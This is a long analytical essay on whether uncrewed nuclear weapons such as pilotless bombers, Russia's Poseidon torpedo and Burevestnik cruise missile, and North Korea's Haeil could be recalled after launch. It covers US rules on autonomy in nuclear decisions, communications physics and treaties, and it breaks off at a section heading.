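The Pentagon's general rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to War on the Rocks, it doesn't require a human in the loop for each tactical use of force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, so the rule could change often.

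Congress may go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would ban the use of autonomy or artificial intelligence for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Because the ban covers detonation as well as launch, it would apply to a weapon already on its way, such as a torpedo waiting off an enemy coast or a drone circling with a bomb aboard, where the decision to detonate comes long after launch.

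The same draft would require autonomous weapons to have human supervisors, a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe way to take manual control. These rules probably wouldn't cover nuclear missiles, because the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human input, and a nuclear missile flies to a target that people have already chosen. An uncrewed bomber with a fixed target might be exempt for the same reason. If the rules did cover nuclear missiles, they would come close to requiring a destruct link.

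The draft also leaves out a ban on using artificial intelligence to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill, so it would do little about retargeting by software. The draft is also not law. By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its own version of the defence bill, but the Senate text had not moved beyond committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). According to Liang, the House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

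In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the firmer of two joint commitments by China and the United States, because both governments published it. It does not cover whether anyone must be able to stop a weapon after launch.

Two years later, President Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use artificial intelligence, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent's version is broad enough to include decisions during a weapon's flight, but neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

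Taken literally, it might even forbid software from turning back an uncrewed bomber that has lost its radio link, which the software should do without waiting for a human. A sensible rule would let software call off an attack by itself but never start one. The Senate draft comes close to this, because it restricts only decisions to launch or detonate.

Russia, whose generals have talked openly about a pilotless nuclear bomber, is not a party to either of the US-Chinese commitments.

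## The case for nuclear aircraft without a crew

In 2009 Adam Lowther, a research professor at the US Air Force's research institute in Alabama, proposed replacing America's nuclear bombers with small pilotless aircraft that would carry only nuclear weapons. His Armed Forces Journal article, *Unmanned and nuclear* (1 June 2009), is probably still the fullest public argument for the idea.

Lowther wanted to build on the X-47B, an experimental Navy drone designed to fly from aircraft carriers. Each aircraft would carry two B61 bombs and cost about $150 million, compared with more than $1 billion for the new bomber the Air Force then hoped to have by 2018. The drone would be stealthy and could use short runways, so the Air Force could spread its aircraft over more bases in a crisis. It could also follow a moving target, circle if it lost the target, and fly into areas too radioactive for a pilot.

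Lowther gave recall a single line in the essay, writing that this aircraft, unlike an ICBM, can turn back until it releases its weapons. He was mainly worried about ageing bombers that could no longer get past modern air defences, and he did not discuss false alarms or rogue officers. The essay therefore contains only a small part of a safety argument for uncrewed bombers.

Lowther expected four objections. The two political ones were that President Obama wanted fewer nuclear weapons and that many Americans saw terrorism as the gravest threat. The other two were that an aircraft without a pilot can't adapt to the unexpected and that many aviators see more accountability and moral certainty when a person is aboard. He thought he could overcome all four, but he hardly answered the two about crews. He wrote that people set the limits of both crewed and uncrewed aircraft, which is true but doesn't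 show that the limits are the same. To address fears that terrorists might get a bomb from a crashed drone, he suggested a safer new warhead, but Congress had already stopped funding it.

His price also looks too low. The X-47B had a range of roughly 2,100 nautical miles, so a nuclear version would have needed tankers or bases much closer to Russia.

### Missiles have no crew either

While arguing in 2011 about what kind of bomber the Pentagon should buy, General Cartwright pointed out that missiles have no crew. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he wanted the Air Force to prove that it needed even an optionally crewed bomber.

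The comparison supports uncrewed bombers more strongly than he suggested, because an uncrewed bomber, unlike a missile, might still return. People who accept nuclear missiles should find uncrewed bombers easier to accept, at least if the bombers stay on the ground until leaders order an attack or believe an enemy attack is coming.

More recent critics of crewed bombers have a different aim. The Stimson Center's *America's New Stealth Jets Don't Need Pilots* (2025) argues that missiles and drones can already do most of the work of the newest crewed jets, including the nuclear-capable B-21. The center's 2026 paper, *The Future of American Airpower*, adds that it makes little sense to send two people in a $700 million aircraft to drop a $25,000 bomb.

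That complaint is reasonable for conventional bombing, where it matters little whether the vehicle returns. In the nuclear role, replacing bombers with missiles would eliminate recall. The Stimson papers are therefore evidence that some analysts want fewer crews, but they don't make the case for a nuclear aircraft that can turn back.

### How long an aircraft can stay up

An aircraft in flight can't be destroyed on its runway. In June 2025 Ukraine hid attack drones in containers near Russian airbases and used them against parked bombers. The Stimson Center cites reports that only 80 serviceable Russian bombers remained out of well over 100. American officials thought Ukraine had destroyed only about ten, but even that was a large loss to cheap drones. An uncrewed bomber parked on the same airfield would have been just as exposed, so it would be safer only in the air.

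Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that B-2 crews had flown for up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft had flown for 80. They gave 64 days as the record for an aircraft that can refuel in flight.

The B-2 figure is slightly low, since one crew flew for more than 44 hours on a mission to Afghanistan in 2001. Crews on such flights have to sleep in turns, and TWZ's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities* mentions a small cot in the B-2 for this purpose. The 64-day record is misleading here, because it belongs to a Cessna that took off in 1958 with two men aboard and refuelled from a truck driving beneath it. That flight shows how much refuelling can extend endurance, and it rather undermines the idea that the crew limits how long an aircraft can stay up.

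Uncrewed aircraft have since flown for longer. The solar-powered Zephyr stayed up for 64 days in 2022 and 67 days in 2025, but it weighs only about 75 kilograms, less than a quarter as much as a B61 bomb. The Global Hawk, a large jet drone, can fly for a little over 30 hours without refueling. Eighty hours is therefore still plausible for a nuclear drone, provided it can refuel in the air.

Suppose a country wants 12 bombers on patrol at all times, in an area ten hours' flight from their base. If each sortie lasts 40 hours, an aircraft spends 20 of them on patrol, so the country needs 24 aircraft in the air. Extending the sortie to 80 hours gives 60 hours on patrol and reduces the number in the air to 16. It also reduces the take-offs needed for each place in the patrol from about 438 a year to 146, which is an advantage because every take-off with a nuclear weapon carries some risk.

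But tankers need runways too. If a surprise attack destroyed those runways, the bombers on patrol would have only the fuel in their tanks, and leaders might have hours rather than days to decide what to do with them.

### Nobody aboard to lose or to rebel

An uncrewed bomber puts no aircrew at risk, but few American officers have found this a sufficient reason to remove the pilots. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Manned, Unmanned on the Merits*, the retired general Christopher Miller says that pilots have always gone into danger, and that a better reason would be a mission the aircraft could not do with people aboard. A patrol lasting several days might be such a mission.

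An uncrewed aircraft also has no crew who could defect with it or turn it against their own government. In 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew his MiG-25 fighter to Japan, and during the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, rebel pilots bombed the parliament in Ankara. Neither case involved a nuclear weapon, but a government that doubts its officers' loyalty would find the danger plausible.

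Horowitz and colleagues suggest that such a government might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. That would protect it from a disloyal crew, but fewer people could object to a reckless order. Insiders would also still be a threat, since a rogue programmer or somebody with the command codes might take many bombers, while a rogue crew can take one.

Removing the crew achieves more for a country whose bombs have no good coded lock. With such a lock, a crew who steal the aircraft still can't easily use the bomb.

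### What the aircraft replaces

Whether an uncrewed bomber makes nuclear forces safer depends on what a country would otherwise have.

Replacing missiles with uncrewed bombers should considerably increase protection against mistaken launches. A country that replaced 100 missiles with 100 uncrewed bombers could send the bombers up on a doubtful warning under the fail-safe procedure, as SAC planned to do with its crewed bombers, and bring them back if the alarm proved false.

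The country has to retire the missiles, because otherwise leaders who believe a false alarm will still have to decide whether to fire them. The bombers would also need to carry gravity bombs, as Lowther proposed, because the chance of recall would end much sooner with cruise missiles.

Uncrewed aircraft would probably also improve protection against unauthorized use by the country's own officers, because headquarters would have hours and a radio link to bring an aircraft back after a rogue launch. It is less clear whether they would improve protection against outsiders, because a hijacker could attack that link, whereas a missile in flight has none.

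Replacing a crewed bomber with an uncrewed aircraft on the same mission gains little. Both turn back when no go order arrives, and both can receive a recall. The uncrewed aircraft is slightly worse in a mistaken attack, since nobody aboard can refuse the order or try another radio when the usual one fails. It removes the danger of a rogue crew, but also the honest crew who might notice a forged order or shut down faulty software. Protection against unauthorized use probably falls for a country with reliable officers and locked weapons, such as the United States, but might rise for a country that has neither.

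The worst case is when drones replace bombers that would have stayed on the ground. American bombers are normally off alert, with no nuclear weapons aboard. Sending up nuclear-armed drones in their place would weaken protection against unauthorized use by creating opportunities for theft, hijacking and software faults that do not exist today.

Nuclear aircraft without a crew could make mistaken launches either less or more likely. Leaders who know that some of their bombers are safe in the air have less reason to fire missiles on an uncertain warning. However, Horowitz and colleagues point out that long endurance would let a state keep these aircraft closer to their targets. At 500 miles an hour, a bomber circling 500 miles away needs an hour to arrive after the go order, while one from a base 5,000 miles away needs ten. Keeping the aircraft close would therefore remove most of the time for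 recall. It would also put armed aircraft near a country that might mistake one drifting off course for an attack.

More hours in the air also mean more chances of a crash with nuclear weapons aboard, a risk that bombers parked without their weapons avoid. The 16 uncrewed bombers in the earlier example would together fly about 140,000 hours a year. At one crash per 100,000 hours, which is within the normal range for military aircraft, they would have about three crashes every two years. A crewed patrol would have about four in the same period, because it needs 24 aircraft in the air.

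Modern American bombs contain explosives that are much less likely to go off in a crash than those of the 1960s, when accidents helped to end SAC's airborne alert. A crash could still leave a nuclear weapon on the seabed or in another country. As Popular Science describes the objection, a commander who loses a surveillance drone loses some intelligence, but losing a nuclear-armed bomber would be far worse.

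### Who has shown interest

Russian generals have talked most openly about pilotless bombers. Lieutenant General Anatoly Zhikharev, the commander who raised the idea in August 2012, thought such an aircraft could appear "around 2040-2050", according to *Russia could deploy unmanned bomber after 2040*, a report by the news agencies IANS and RIA Novosti. In December 2019 another general, Sergey Kobylash, said Russia would have a new unmanned strategic bomber by 2040.

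C4ISRNET's *Will Russia's nuclear-armed bombers in 2040 be drones* (2020) treats Kobylash's statement as an aspiration and notes that he did not explicitly mention putting nuclear weapons on the drone. Russia's strategic bombers do carry nuclear weapons, so it is natural to infer that this one would too. Still, treating the statement as an aspiration seems right, because a date 20 years away is a weak commitment. Even PAK DA, the bomber that Russia plans to build first, has been delayed. In 2012 Russia expected it around 2025, and by 2020 the analyst Samuel Bendett was talking of 2027 and wondering whether it would have an uncrewed version.

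China has the more impressive aircraft, but there is less evidence that it is meant to carry nuclear weapons. In September 2025 satellite images of a test base in Xinjiang revealed a huge drone, shaped like a B-2, that observers call the GJ-X. TWZ's *China's Huge 'GJ-X' Stealth Drone Appears To Have Been Spotted* puts its wingspan at about 42 metres, roughly ten metres less than a B-2's, and reports on footage from October 2025 that seems to show it flying.

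The Strategist's *China may soon reach far into the Pacific with many uncrewed bombers* (2025) suggests that the size and shape of the GJ-X and the smaller CH-7 drone could imply a role in China's nuclear forces. This is weak evidence, because a long-range spy plane needs a similar size and shape. Asia Times reports that analysts disagree about whether the GJ-X is meant for reconnaissance, combat or bombing.

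The best public inventory does not support the nuclear theory. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) list one type of nuclear-capable Chinese bomber, the crewed H-6N, and estimate that China has about 20 for the nuclear mission. They also think China stores nearly all its warheads away from the vehicles that would carry them. Flying nuclear-armed patrols would be a sharp change of policy even with pilots aboard.

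The H-6N carries a ballistic missile, which cannot be recalled once launched, whether or not the aircraft has a crew. China is also developing a stealth bomber, the H-20, which the Pentagon has expected to have a nuclear role.

In early December 2026, China was preparing to show the CH-7 at the Zhuhai air show. In *China's Largest Publicly Disclosed Stealth Flying Wing Showcased At Zhuhai Airshow*, Trevithick (2026) describes it as mainly a surveillance aircraft that might also have a strike role, and says China has not officially acknowledged its larger flying-wing drones.

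The United States is closest to having a suitable aircraft, the B-21, and plans to buy at least 100, according to Cook. It has not announced any plan to fly nuclear missions without a crew. France intends to pair a future version of its Rafale fighter with a combat drone, but the piloted Rafale will carry the nuclear missile.

North Korea displayed a collection of drones in October 2026. In *Highlights From North Korea's Drone-A-Palooza*, Newdick and Rogoway (2026) call North Korea's design for a stealthy combat drone "very aspirational". No nuclear state has publicly committed to an uncrewed nuclear bomber, though several are building aircraft that might make one possible.

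### Why a weaker nuclear state might choose differently

The United States has submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, so it can keep its bombers on the ground. Scharre told Discover that North Korea, Pakistan and India are in very different positions. Many nuclear states can't build a sophisticated long-range bomber that would survive enemy air defences, and a drone might look like an affordable alternative. A government that fears losing its whole force in one attack may accept a higher risk of accidents to keep a few weapons always in the air.

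This explains why a state might want nuclear-armed drones, but it is a weaker argument for buying them. Horowitz and colleagues note that cheaper drones are less likely to survive. The Houthis in Yemen, whose air defences are far weaker than those of India or the United States, have shot down more than a dozen American MQ-9s. A frightened state could keep its drones over its own territory, but they would still have to cross the enemy's defences to retaliate.

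Such a state would also have to decide what its drones should do if they lost their communications link. Under the fail-safe procedure, an enemy could cancel the retaliation by destroying the transmitters, which is what the state feared, so it would be tempted to program its drones to attack if they received no signal.

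## Poseidon and Burevestnik, uncrewed weapons that travel for hours or days

Russia has tested two uncrewed nuclear weapons that could travel for many hours or even days. Poseidon is a giant torpedo and Burevestnik is a cruise missile, each powered by a small nuclear reactor. Fuel barely limits their range, so both can take long detours around an enemy's defences. Leaders would also have far more time to change their minds than after launching a ballistic missile, but they could use that time only if an order could reach the weapon. Russia has said very little about whether one could.

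President Vladimir Putin announced both weapons in 2018, and Russian commentators usually present them as an answer to American missile defence. *Эксперт отметил роль ракеты "Буревестник" в обеспечении стратегического баланса* (Мулько, 2026) reports an interview with the state news outlet Vesti in which the magazine editor Igor Korotchenko says that Golden Dome, the planned American shield, is mainly meant to intercept missiles in near-earth orbit. Russia is therefore testing Burevestnik, a missile that flies low, while Poseidon, a torpedo, avoids the shield altogether.

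### Poseidon's tests and its submarine

Even Poseidon's size is uncertain. 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Russian newspaper Izvestia, gives the weapon's length as about 20 metres, while Nilsen's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (2026) gives 24 metres. Nilsen also reports a range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres, and the Chinese report gives a speed of 60 to 70 knots. No public measurements confirm these figures.

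In late October 2025 Putin said that a submarine had launched a Poseidon with its booster engine and that the reactor had then started and run "for a certain period of time". If that is true, Russia has a working underwater reactor, but the statement doesn't show that the torpedo can cross an ocean.

The evidence is better for the Khabarovsk, the submarine that will carry Poseidon. Russian military blogs reported that it left its shipyard for the White Sea on 17 August 2026, although neither the shipyard nor state media announced the voyage. Construction began in 2014, and Russia planned to have the submarine in service by 2020. It can reportedly carry six Poseidons. A second submarine is under construction, and Russia plans a third.

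The Khabarovsk may join the navy in the next year or two, and Russian experts guess that the first Poseidons will go on patrol before 2030. Until then, an older submarine, the Belgorod, will probably carry out the tests. Poseidon therefore appears to be still in development at the end of 2026.

Poseidon's main purpose is retaliation. Nilsen describes it as a weapon for use after the first exchange of nuclear strikes. The Russian analyst Dmitry Boltenkov told Izvestia that it would destroy an enemy's coast anywhere and raise a tsunami. A large nuclear explosion could destroy a port, but the tsunami is doubtful, because an explosion makes shorter waves than an earthquake does, and these lose much of their energy in shallow coastal water. An expert quoted by Nilsen's newspaper, the Barents Observer, considers Poseidon primarily a psychological weapon.

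### Two days to the target

The torpedo's travel time depends on where it starts and how fast it goes. Seattle is about 2,900 nautical miles from Kamchatka, where Russia bases its Pacific nuclear submarines, and New York is roughly 4,000 by sea from the Kola Peninsula. A submarine could also carry the torpedo much closer before launching it, perhaps to within 750 miles of the coast.

| Distance | At 70 knots | At 60 knots | At 30 knots |
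|---|---|---|---|
| 2,900 nautical miles | 41 hours | 48 hours | 97 hours |
| 4,000 nautical miles | 57 hours | 67 hours | 133 hours |
| 750 nautical miles | 10.7 hours | 12.5 hours | 25 hours |

The slowest speed is included because a vehicle travelling at 70 knots under water is very loud. Russia might prefer it to travel slowly most of the way and speed up at the end, in which case a trip to New York could take most of a week.

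A journey this long leaves more time than a missile's flight to respond to a false alarm. If the alarm proved false half an hour after launch, the torpedo would still be almost two days from Seattle. Even if Russia couldn't stop it, it could warn the United States, which could begin to evacuate the city and try to intercept the torpedo. Boltenkov thinks only certain torpedoes could catch it, and only with great luck, but the American navy would have time to get ahead of it.

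### A ceasefire with a torpedo still at sea

Suppose Russia and the United States have exchanged a few nuclear strikes. At noon on Monday, a Russian submarine off the Kola Peninsula launches a Poseidon at New York. On Tuesday morning the two governments agree to a ceasefire, but the torpedo doesn't reach New York until about 9 p.m. on Wednesday.

If Russia can't recall the weapon, the ceasefire may not last beyond Wednesday. Americans would see a city destroyed a day and a half after Russia had promised to stop fighting, and the president would face enormous pressure to retaliate. Russia could truthfully say that the attack began before the agreement, but that would be hard to accept. Ballistic missiles rarely cause this problem, because the two sides can wait half an hour for the last ones to land and then assess the damage.

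Russia could reveal the torpedo during the negotiations, and would have strong reasons to. But the Americans would then have to decide whether to sign a ceasefire while a nuclear weapon was on its way to New York. They might also suspect that Russia could stop it and was pretending otherwise to extract concessions. The 1971 Accidents Agreement doesn't clearly cover this case, because the launch was deliberate.

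Boltenkov says that Poseidon could attack groups of warships. A strike on a fleet is the kind of limited attack after which leaders might try to end a war, so the ability to recall the weapon could matter. Recall would probably matter less in the use Nilsen describes, after an all-out war, when there may be no government left to sign a ceasefire and few cities left to save.

The problem would also be much smaller if the torpedo waited off the coast and needed a further order to attack, because the ceasefire would then hold even if no message reached it. According to 凤凰网, Boltenkov says that Poseidon can wait motionless in the ocean and set off as soon as it receives a signal. Nobody has confirmed this, and even if he is right, it may be impossible to stop the torpedo after it has set off.

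### Why radio hardly reaches a deep vehicle

Salt water conducts electricity. When a radio wave enters the sea, it drives small electric currents in the water, and these turn the wave's energy into heat. The wave therefore fades quickly, and a high-frequency wave fades faster than a low-frequency one. The depth at which its strength has fallen to about 37 percent is the skin depth, which in sea water is roughly

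$$\delta \approx \frac{250}{\sqrt{f}}\ \text{metres},$$

where $f$ is the frequency in hertz. The strength falls to 37 percent again over each further skin depth.

Navies often send messages to submarines at about 20,000 hertz. The skin depth at that frequency is less than two metres, so the signal can reach an antenna near the surface but not a vehicle 100 metres down. The microwave signal that Frankel proposed for missiles would fade within about a centimetre of water.

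Extremely low frequencies do better. Russia has a transmitter on the Kola Peninsula that works at 82 hertz, where the skin depth is about 28 metres. At a depth of 100 metres, the signal still has about 3 percent of the strength it had just below the surface. At 1,000 metres, Poseidon's reported maximum depth, it has passed through 36 skin depths and its strength has fallen by a factor of

$$e^{-36} \approx 2 \times 10^{-16}.$$

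No practical increase in transmitter power would make up for that.

These very slow waves also carry very little information. A navy can use them to tell a submarine to come up and listen on another frequency, but not to send long instructions. A recall order might be short enough to send this way to a Poseidon travelling at a depth of 100 metres. New target coordinates and proof that the order was genuine would take much longer to send.

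Sound travels far better than radio in the sea. In 1991 oceanographers lowered loudspeakers into the water near Heard Island, in the southern Indian Ocean, and receivers off both coasts of North America picked up the signal. Sound covers about 1.5 kilometres a second in water, so it would take about 80 minutes to travel the 4,000 nautical miles from Kola to New York. That is quick enough to stop a torpedo still two days from its target. But the torpedo would have to detect a faint signal over its own noise, and an enemy could detect the signal too.

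Designers could instead program Poseidon to slow down and rise at set times, or to send up a buoy with an antenna. Leaders would then have several chances to stop it, but each would make it easier for an enemy to find. A crewed submarine faces much the same trade-off when it comes up to receive messages. Russia hasn't said whether Poseidon does any of this, or what it would do if it received no message.

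### Whether Poseidon chooses its own target

A torpedo aimed at a harbour has a target that people chose before launch. It only has to determine its position and follow a route to that fixed point, which is difficult after two days without satellite signals.

Ships are different because they move. A fleet moving at 30 knots can travel more than 300 miles before a Poseidon launched from 750 nautical miles away arrives. Even a very large warhead wouldn't cover that much ocean, so the torpedo would need either new information from its operators or sensors and software that could find the fleet and distinguish it from other ships. If Boltenkov is right that Poseidon can attack warships, it probably has a communications link or some ability to select targets. Of the two, only a link might help operators recall it.

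This is an inference from one analyst's remark, and he may have been repeating an ambition. Horowitz and colleagues write that states might want torpedoes that could select targets or counter defences by themselves, to make retaliation more certain. That is a plausible motive for Russia, but it isn't evidence about what the designers have built.

### Burevestnik's 15-hour flight

The evidence of a long journey is better for Burevestnik. On 21 October 2025 it took off from Novaya Zemlya, a Russian archipelago in the Arctic, flew north-east and then circled for hours, according to NPR's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026). Russia's most senior general, Valery Gerasimov, told Putin that it had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours.

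*Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that Norwegian military intelligence watched the test from a distance and later confirmed it. Norwegian officials said the missile flew much longer than before, but they didn't give a time or distance. The long flight is therefore well supported, but the exact figures come only from Russia. Those figures are at least consistent with each other, because they imply an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly that of an airliner.

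Militarnyi's *Russia Likely Preparing New Test of “Nuclear-Powered” Burevestnik Missile* (2026) says Russia test-launched Burevestnik at least 13 times between 2016 and 2019, and that only two of the launches were even partly successful. Russia also claimed a successful flight in 2023.

In August 2026, Russia seemed to be preparing for another test. Two aircraft that track missiles and collect their data arrived on Novaya Zemlya, ships took up positions on both sides of the archipelago, and Russia restricted flights over part of the Barents Sea. One observer warned that this might be only a rehearsal. Nilsen (2026) reported in *Bombers carrying Kh-101 missiles flew off Northern Norway* that testing was well under way by mid-September, but that nobody had published news of a successful or failed launch. No launch appears to have become public since, so the October 2025 flight is still the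 latest on record.

### The MIT model

In June 2026, Hecla and Kemp, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, a detailed attempt to work out how the missile flies. They began with videos from Russia's defence ministry. One showed the missile in a factory next to a workbench, a fire extinguisher and a pallet truck. The researchers identified the manufacturers of these objects, looked up the objects' sizes and used them as a scale to measure the missile.

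They measured the missile as 9.5 metres long, with a wingspan of 5.6 metres. From its shape they estimated how much thrust it would need, then modelled the engines that might supply it and the radiation that a reactor would produce. They conclude that Burevestnik flies below the speed of sound, probably with a direct-cycle nuclear turbojet.

An ordinary turbojet compresses air, heats it by burning fuel and lets it rush out of the back. In the direct-cycle version, a reactor takes the place of the burning fuel, and the air passes straight through the reactor core. Hecla and Kemp almost entirely rule out a ramjet, an engine that relies on the missile's speed to compress the air. (Militarnyi reports that they found a ramjet, which is a mistake.)

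The missile's reactor would produce about 4.3 megawatts of heat in level flight. The missile might need more than 15 megawatts during a climb or its final manoeuvres, and could burn some chemical fuel to make up the difference.

Air that passes through a reactor comes out radioactive. Using Hecla and Kemp's estimate of at least 5 terabecquerels of radioactive gas for each megawatt-hour, a 15-hour flight would release more than

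$$4.3 \times 15 \times 5 \approx 320\ \text{terabecquerels}.$$

Some of this gas decays within hours, but existing monitoring stations might detect part of it. A missile that circled for a week would release about 11 times as much.

The model assumes that the videos show the real missile and that most of its power comes from the reactor. The first assumption is reasonable, since the researchers found a consistent shape in the factory and flight footage, and Norway's confirmation of a long flight makes the second more plausible. But a missile's wings and engine don't show what radio or guidance software it carries. Hecla and Kemp's only evidence on autonomy is informal statements by Russian military spokespeople. These hint that the missile may change its route by itself to avoid defences, which is different from choosing a new target.

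### Would loitering give leaders time?

Hecla and Kemp think Burevestnik could fly for days or weeks, waiting in the air or looking for gaps in an enemy's defences. In principle, Russia could launch it on an uncertain warning, keep it circling over the Arctic and send it to its target only after confirming the attack. This would resemble the fail-safe procedure for bombers. Even a direct flight of about 7,000 kilometres from Novaya Zemlya to Washington would take seven and a half hours, long enough to discover most false alarms.

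Orders should also be easier to send to Burevestnik than to Poseidon, because air barely weakens radio signals. But the earth's curve limits their range. A missile flying 50 metres above the sea can receive line-of-sight signals from a transmitter at sea level only within about 25 kilometres. To reach it from farther away, Russia would need an aircraft, a satellite or lower frequencies that follow the earth's surface. Russia has satellites in tilted orbits that cover the Arctic, including the area near the pole that satellites above the equator can't reach.

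The aircraft that Russia sends to its tests can track the missile and receive its data. It isn't clear whether the crews can also send the missile commands. An armed missile, like an armed American one, might not carry the test equipment.

Russia might also not intend to use the missile this way. People who speak for its military have called Burevestnik a "revenge" weapon, and a country is unlikely to want to recall a missile it launched after a real nuclear attack. But Hecla and Kemp point out that a missile able to wait and then strike at an exact time could also be useful in a first strike. An enemy who discovered several circling over the Arctic would struggle to tell whether Russia was being cautious or preparing to attack.

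### Calling back a flying reactor

A recalled bomber lands on a runway, but an armed Burevestnik called back to Russia would presumably come down in the sea, carrying a nuclear warhead and a reactor that had just been running. The missile's test flights appear to end in the sea, where ships watch it hit the water and help to recover it.

On 8 August 2019, an explosion near the village of Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five Russian nuclear specialists who were recovering a Burevestnik. Russia's weather service briefly published readings that showed short-lived products of nuclear fission. Hecla and Kemp consider these readings, together with American intelligence statements, strong evidence that the missile carried a reactor and that the explosion was a criticality accident, in which a nuclear chain reaction starts or grows out of control.

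Ditching the missile in deep water far from Russia would put fewer people in danger, but it would leave a reactor and a warhead on the seabed, where another country might look for them. This would be an abort rather than a recall, because the weapon would not return.

Russia would probably lose a Burevestnik even if it recalled the missile. When the United States sent up bombers in a false alarm, it used some fuel and could fly the same aircraft the next day. If Russia launched ten Burevestniks, it would have to recover or abandon ten reactors. Loitering could give Russia's leaders time to recall the missile, but they would have good reason not to launch it until they were sure the warning was real.

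### Snark and Pluto

American engineers studied a similar weapon more than 60 years ago, a nuclear-powered version of the Snark cruise missile. Snark was a subsonic intercontinental missile with an ordinary jet engine, and it briefly entered service around 1960. The nuclear version could have flown for up to 200 hours at nine-tenths of the speed of sound, enough to circle the earth about five times. Hecla and Kemp say it is the only published design for a subsonic nuclear-powered cruise missile before Burevestnik.

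Snark also shows that a long-range cruise missile can come back. On some test flights, it returned to Cape Canaveral in Florida and landed on a runway on skids. The missiles carried neither a reactor nor a warhead. In December 1956, another Snark flew off course and disappeared over Brazil after attempts to destroy it by radio reportedly failed.

Pluto would have flown at treetop height at three and a half times the speed of sound, dropping nuclear weapons on separate targets hours or even days apart. Engineers ground-tested a full-scale 460-megawatt engine, about a hundred times as powerful as the reactor that Hecla and Kemp estimate for Burevestnik. A stop order would have spared the remaining targets if it could have reached such a missile halfway through its route.

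Neither nuclear-powered missile ever flew. According to Hecla and Kemp, both projects ended because Congress saw no clear military purpose for them, not because the engineering had failed. Ballistic missiles could already reach their targets in half an hour. Russia is interested in getting past missile defences, which gives nuclear-powered missiles a purpose again, and other countries may be interested too. Most of the recent papers on uncrewed nuclear-powered aircraft come from China, although those published since 2018 have all been computer studies.

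### North Korea's Haeil

North Korea claims to have a much slower weapon of the same kind. In March 2023 it announced that an underwater drone called Haeil ("tsunami") had cruised for more than 59 hours at depths of 80 to 150 metres and then exploded a test warhead. The next month it said another version had covered a simulated 1,000 kilometres in about 71 hours. South Korea's military suspected the claims were exaggerated.

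The second claim implies a speed of about 14 kilometres an hour, or less than 8 knots. At that speed, the roughly 500-kilometre trip from the North Korean port of Wonsan to Busan in South Korea would take about a day and a half. Haeil could therefore create the ceasefire problem even between neighbours, without a reactor or an ocean crossing. Ordinary naval radio wouldn't reach the drone at the depths North Korea reported, and North Korea hasn't said whether it could recall it.

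### What treaties cover

No treaty in force limits how many of these weapons Russia or North Korea can build. New START, which expired in February 2026, didn't automatically limit them either, because it covered land-based and submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. It allowed either side to raise new kinds of weapons for discussion, but Russia maintained that Poseidon and Burevestnik fell outside the treaty.

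The Seabed Treaty of 1971 might bar Russia from leaving Poseidon on the seabed to wait for a signal. The treaty bans its parties, including Russia, from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. Russia would have a hard time arguing that a Poseidon resting on the bottom of the Atlantic was allowed, though an inspector would first have to find it. The treaty wouldn't apply if Poseidon hovered in the water or stayed aboard a submarine.

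The United Nations Security Council has ordered North Korea to give up all its nuclear weapons, which would include an armed Haeil, but North Korea has ignored the order.

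## Whether a recall order can arrive and be trusted

A weapon that can receive a stop order from its owner might also accept one from an enemy. An enemy who can't imitate the order may still be able to block it. The owner can avoid both dangers by leaving out the receiver, but then nobody can recall the weapon.

### When a signal can reach a missile

A transmitter near the launch site can reach a missile while its engines burn and for some minutes afterwards, because the missile is still climbing. But the earth curves away beneath it, and a warhead at height $h$ drops below the horizon of a ground station when its distance along the ground exceeds

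$$d = r\,\arccos\frac{r}{r+h},$$

where $r$ is the earth's radius, 6,370 kilometres. At a height of 1,100 kilometres, $d$ is about 3,500 kilometres, roughly a third of the way along a 10,000-kilometre flight. Beyond that point the owner needs ships, satellites or ground stations further along the route.

In a war, an enemy might attack those relays. Frankel thought a destruct code would most likely be needed when there was no all-out attack and communications were intact. That view is reasonable for a rogue launch in peacetime, but less so for a missile fired by mistake during a conventional war, after both sides have begun jamming each other's satellites.

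The last obstacle is the plasma that forms around a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere. Free electrons in the plasma block radio waves below a frequency of about

$$f \approx 9\sqrt{n}\ \text{hertz},$$

where $n$ is the number of free electrons in a cubic metre. Frankel's signal has a frequency of 3 billion hertz, so about $10^{17}$ electrons per cubic metre would stop it. The gas around a vehicle returning from space can hold ten or even a hundred times as many. Getting through the densest gas would take a frequency about ten times higher, and an antenna that works in every direction would then catch only a hundredth as much of the signal.

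The practical deadline is therefore the start of re-entry, about a minute before detonation according to Allen and Levin's article, which Amida republished.

Links also fail without enemy action. In October 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles. John Noonan, a former launch officer, blamed "one little circuit board", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer*. In 300 shifts of 24 hours, he had seen crews lose contact with a single missile three or four times. The Wyoming case shows that one fault can cut off many weapons at once. Those missiles were in silos connected by buried cables, and a radio link to a warhead in space would have more ways to fail.

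### Four rules for an aircraft that loses its link

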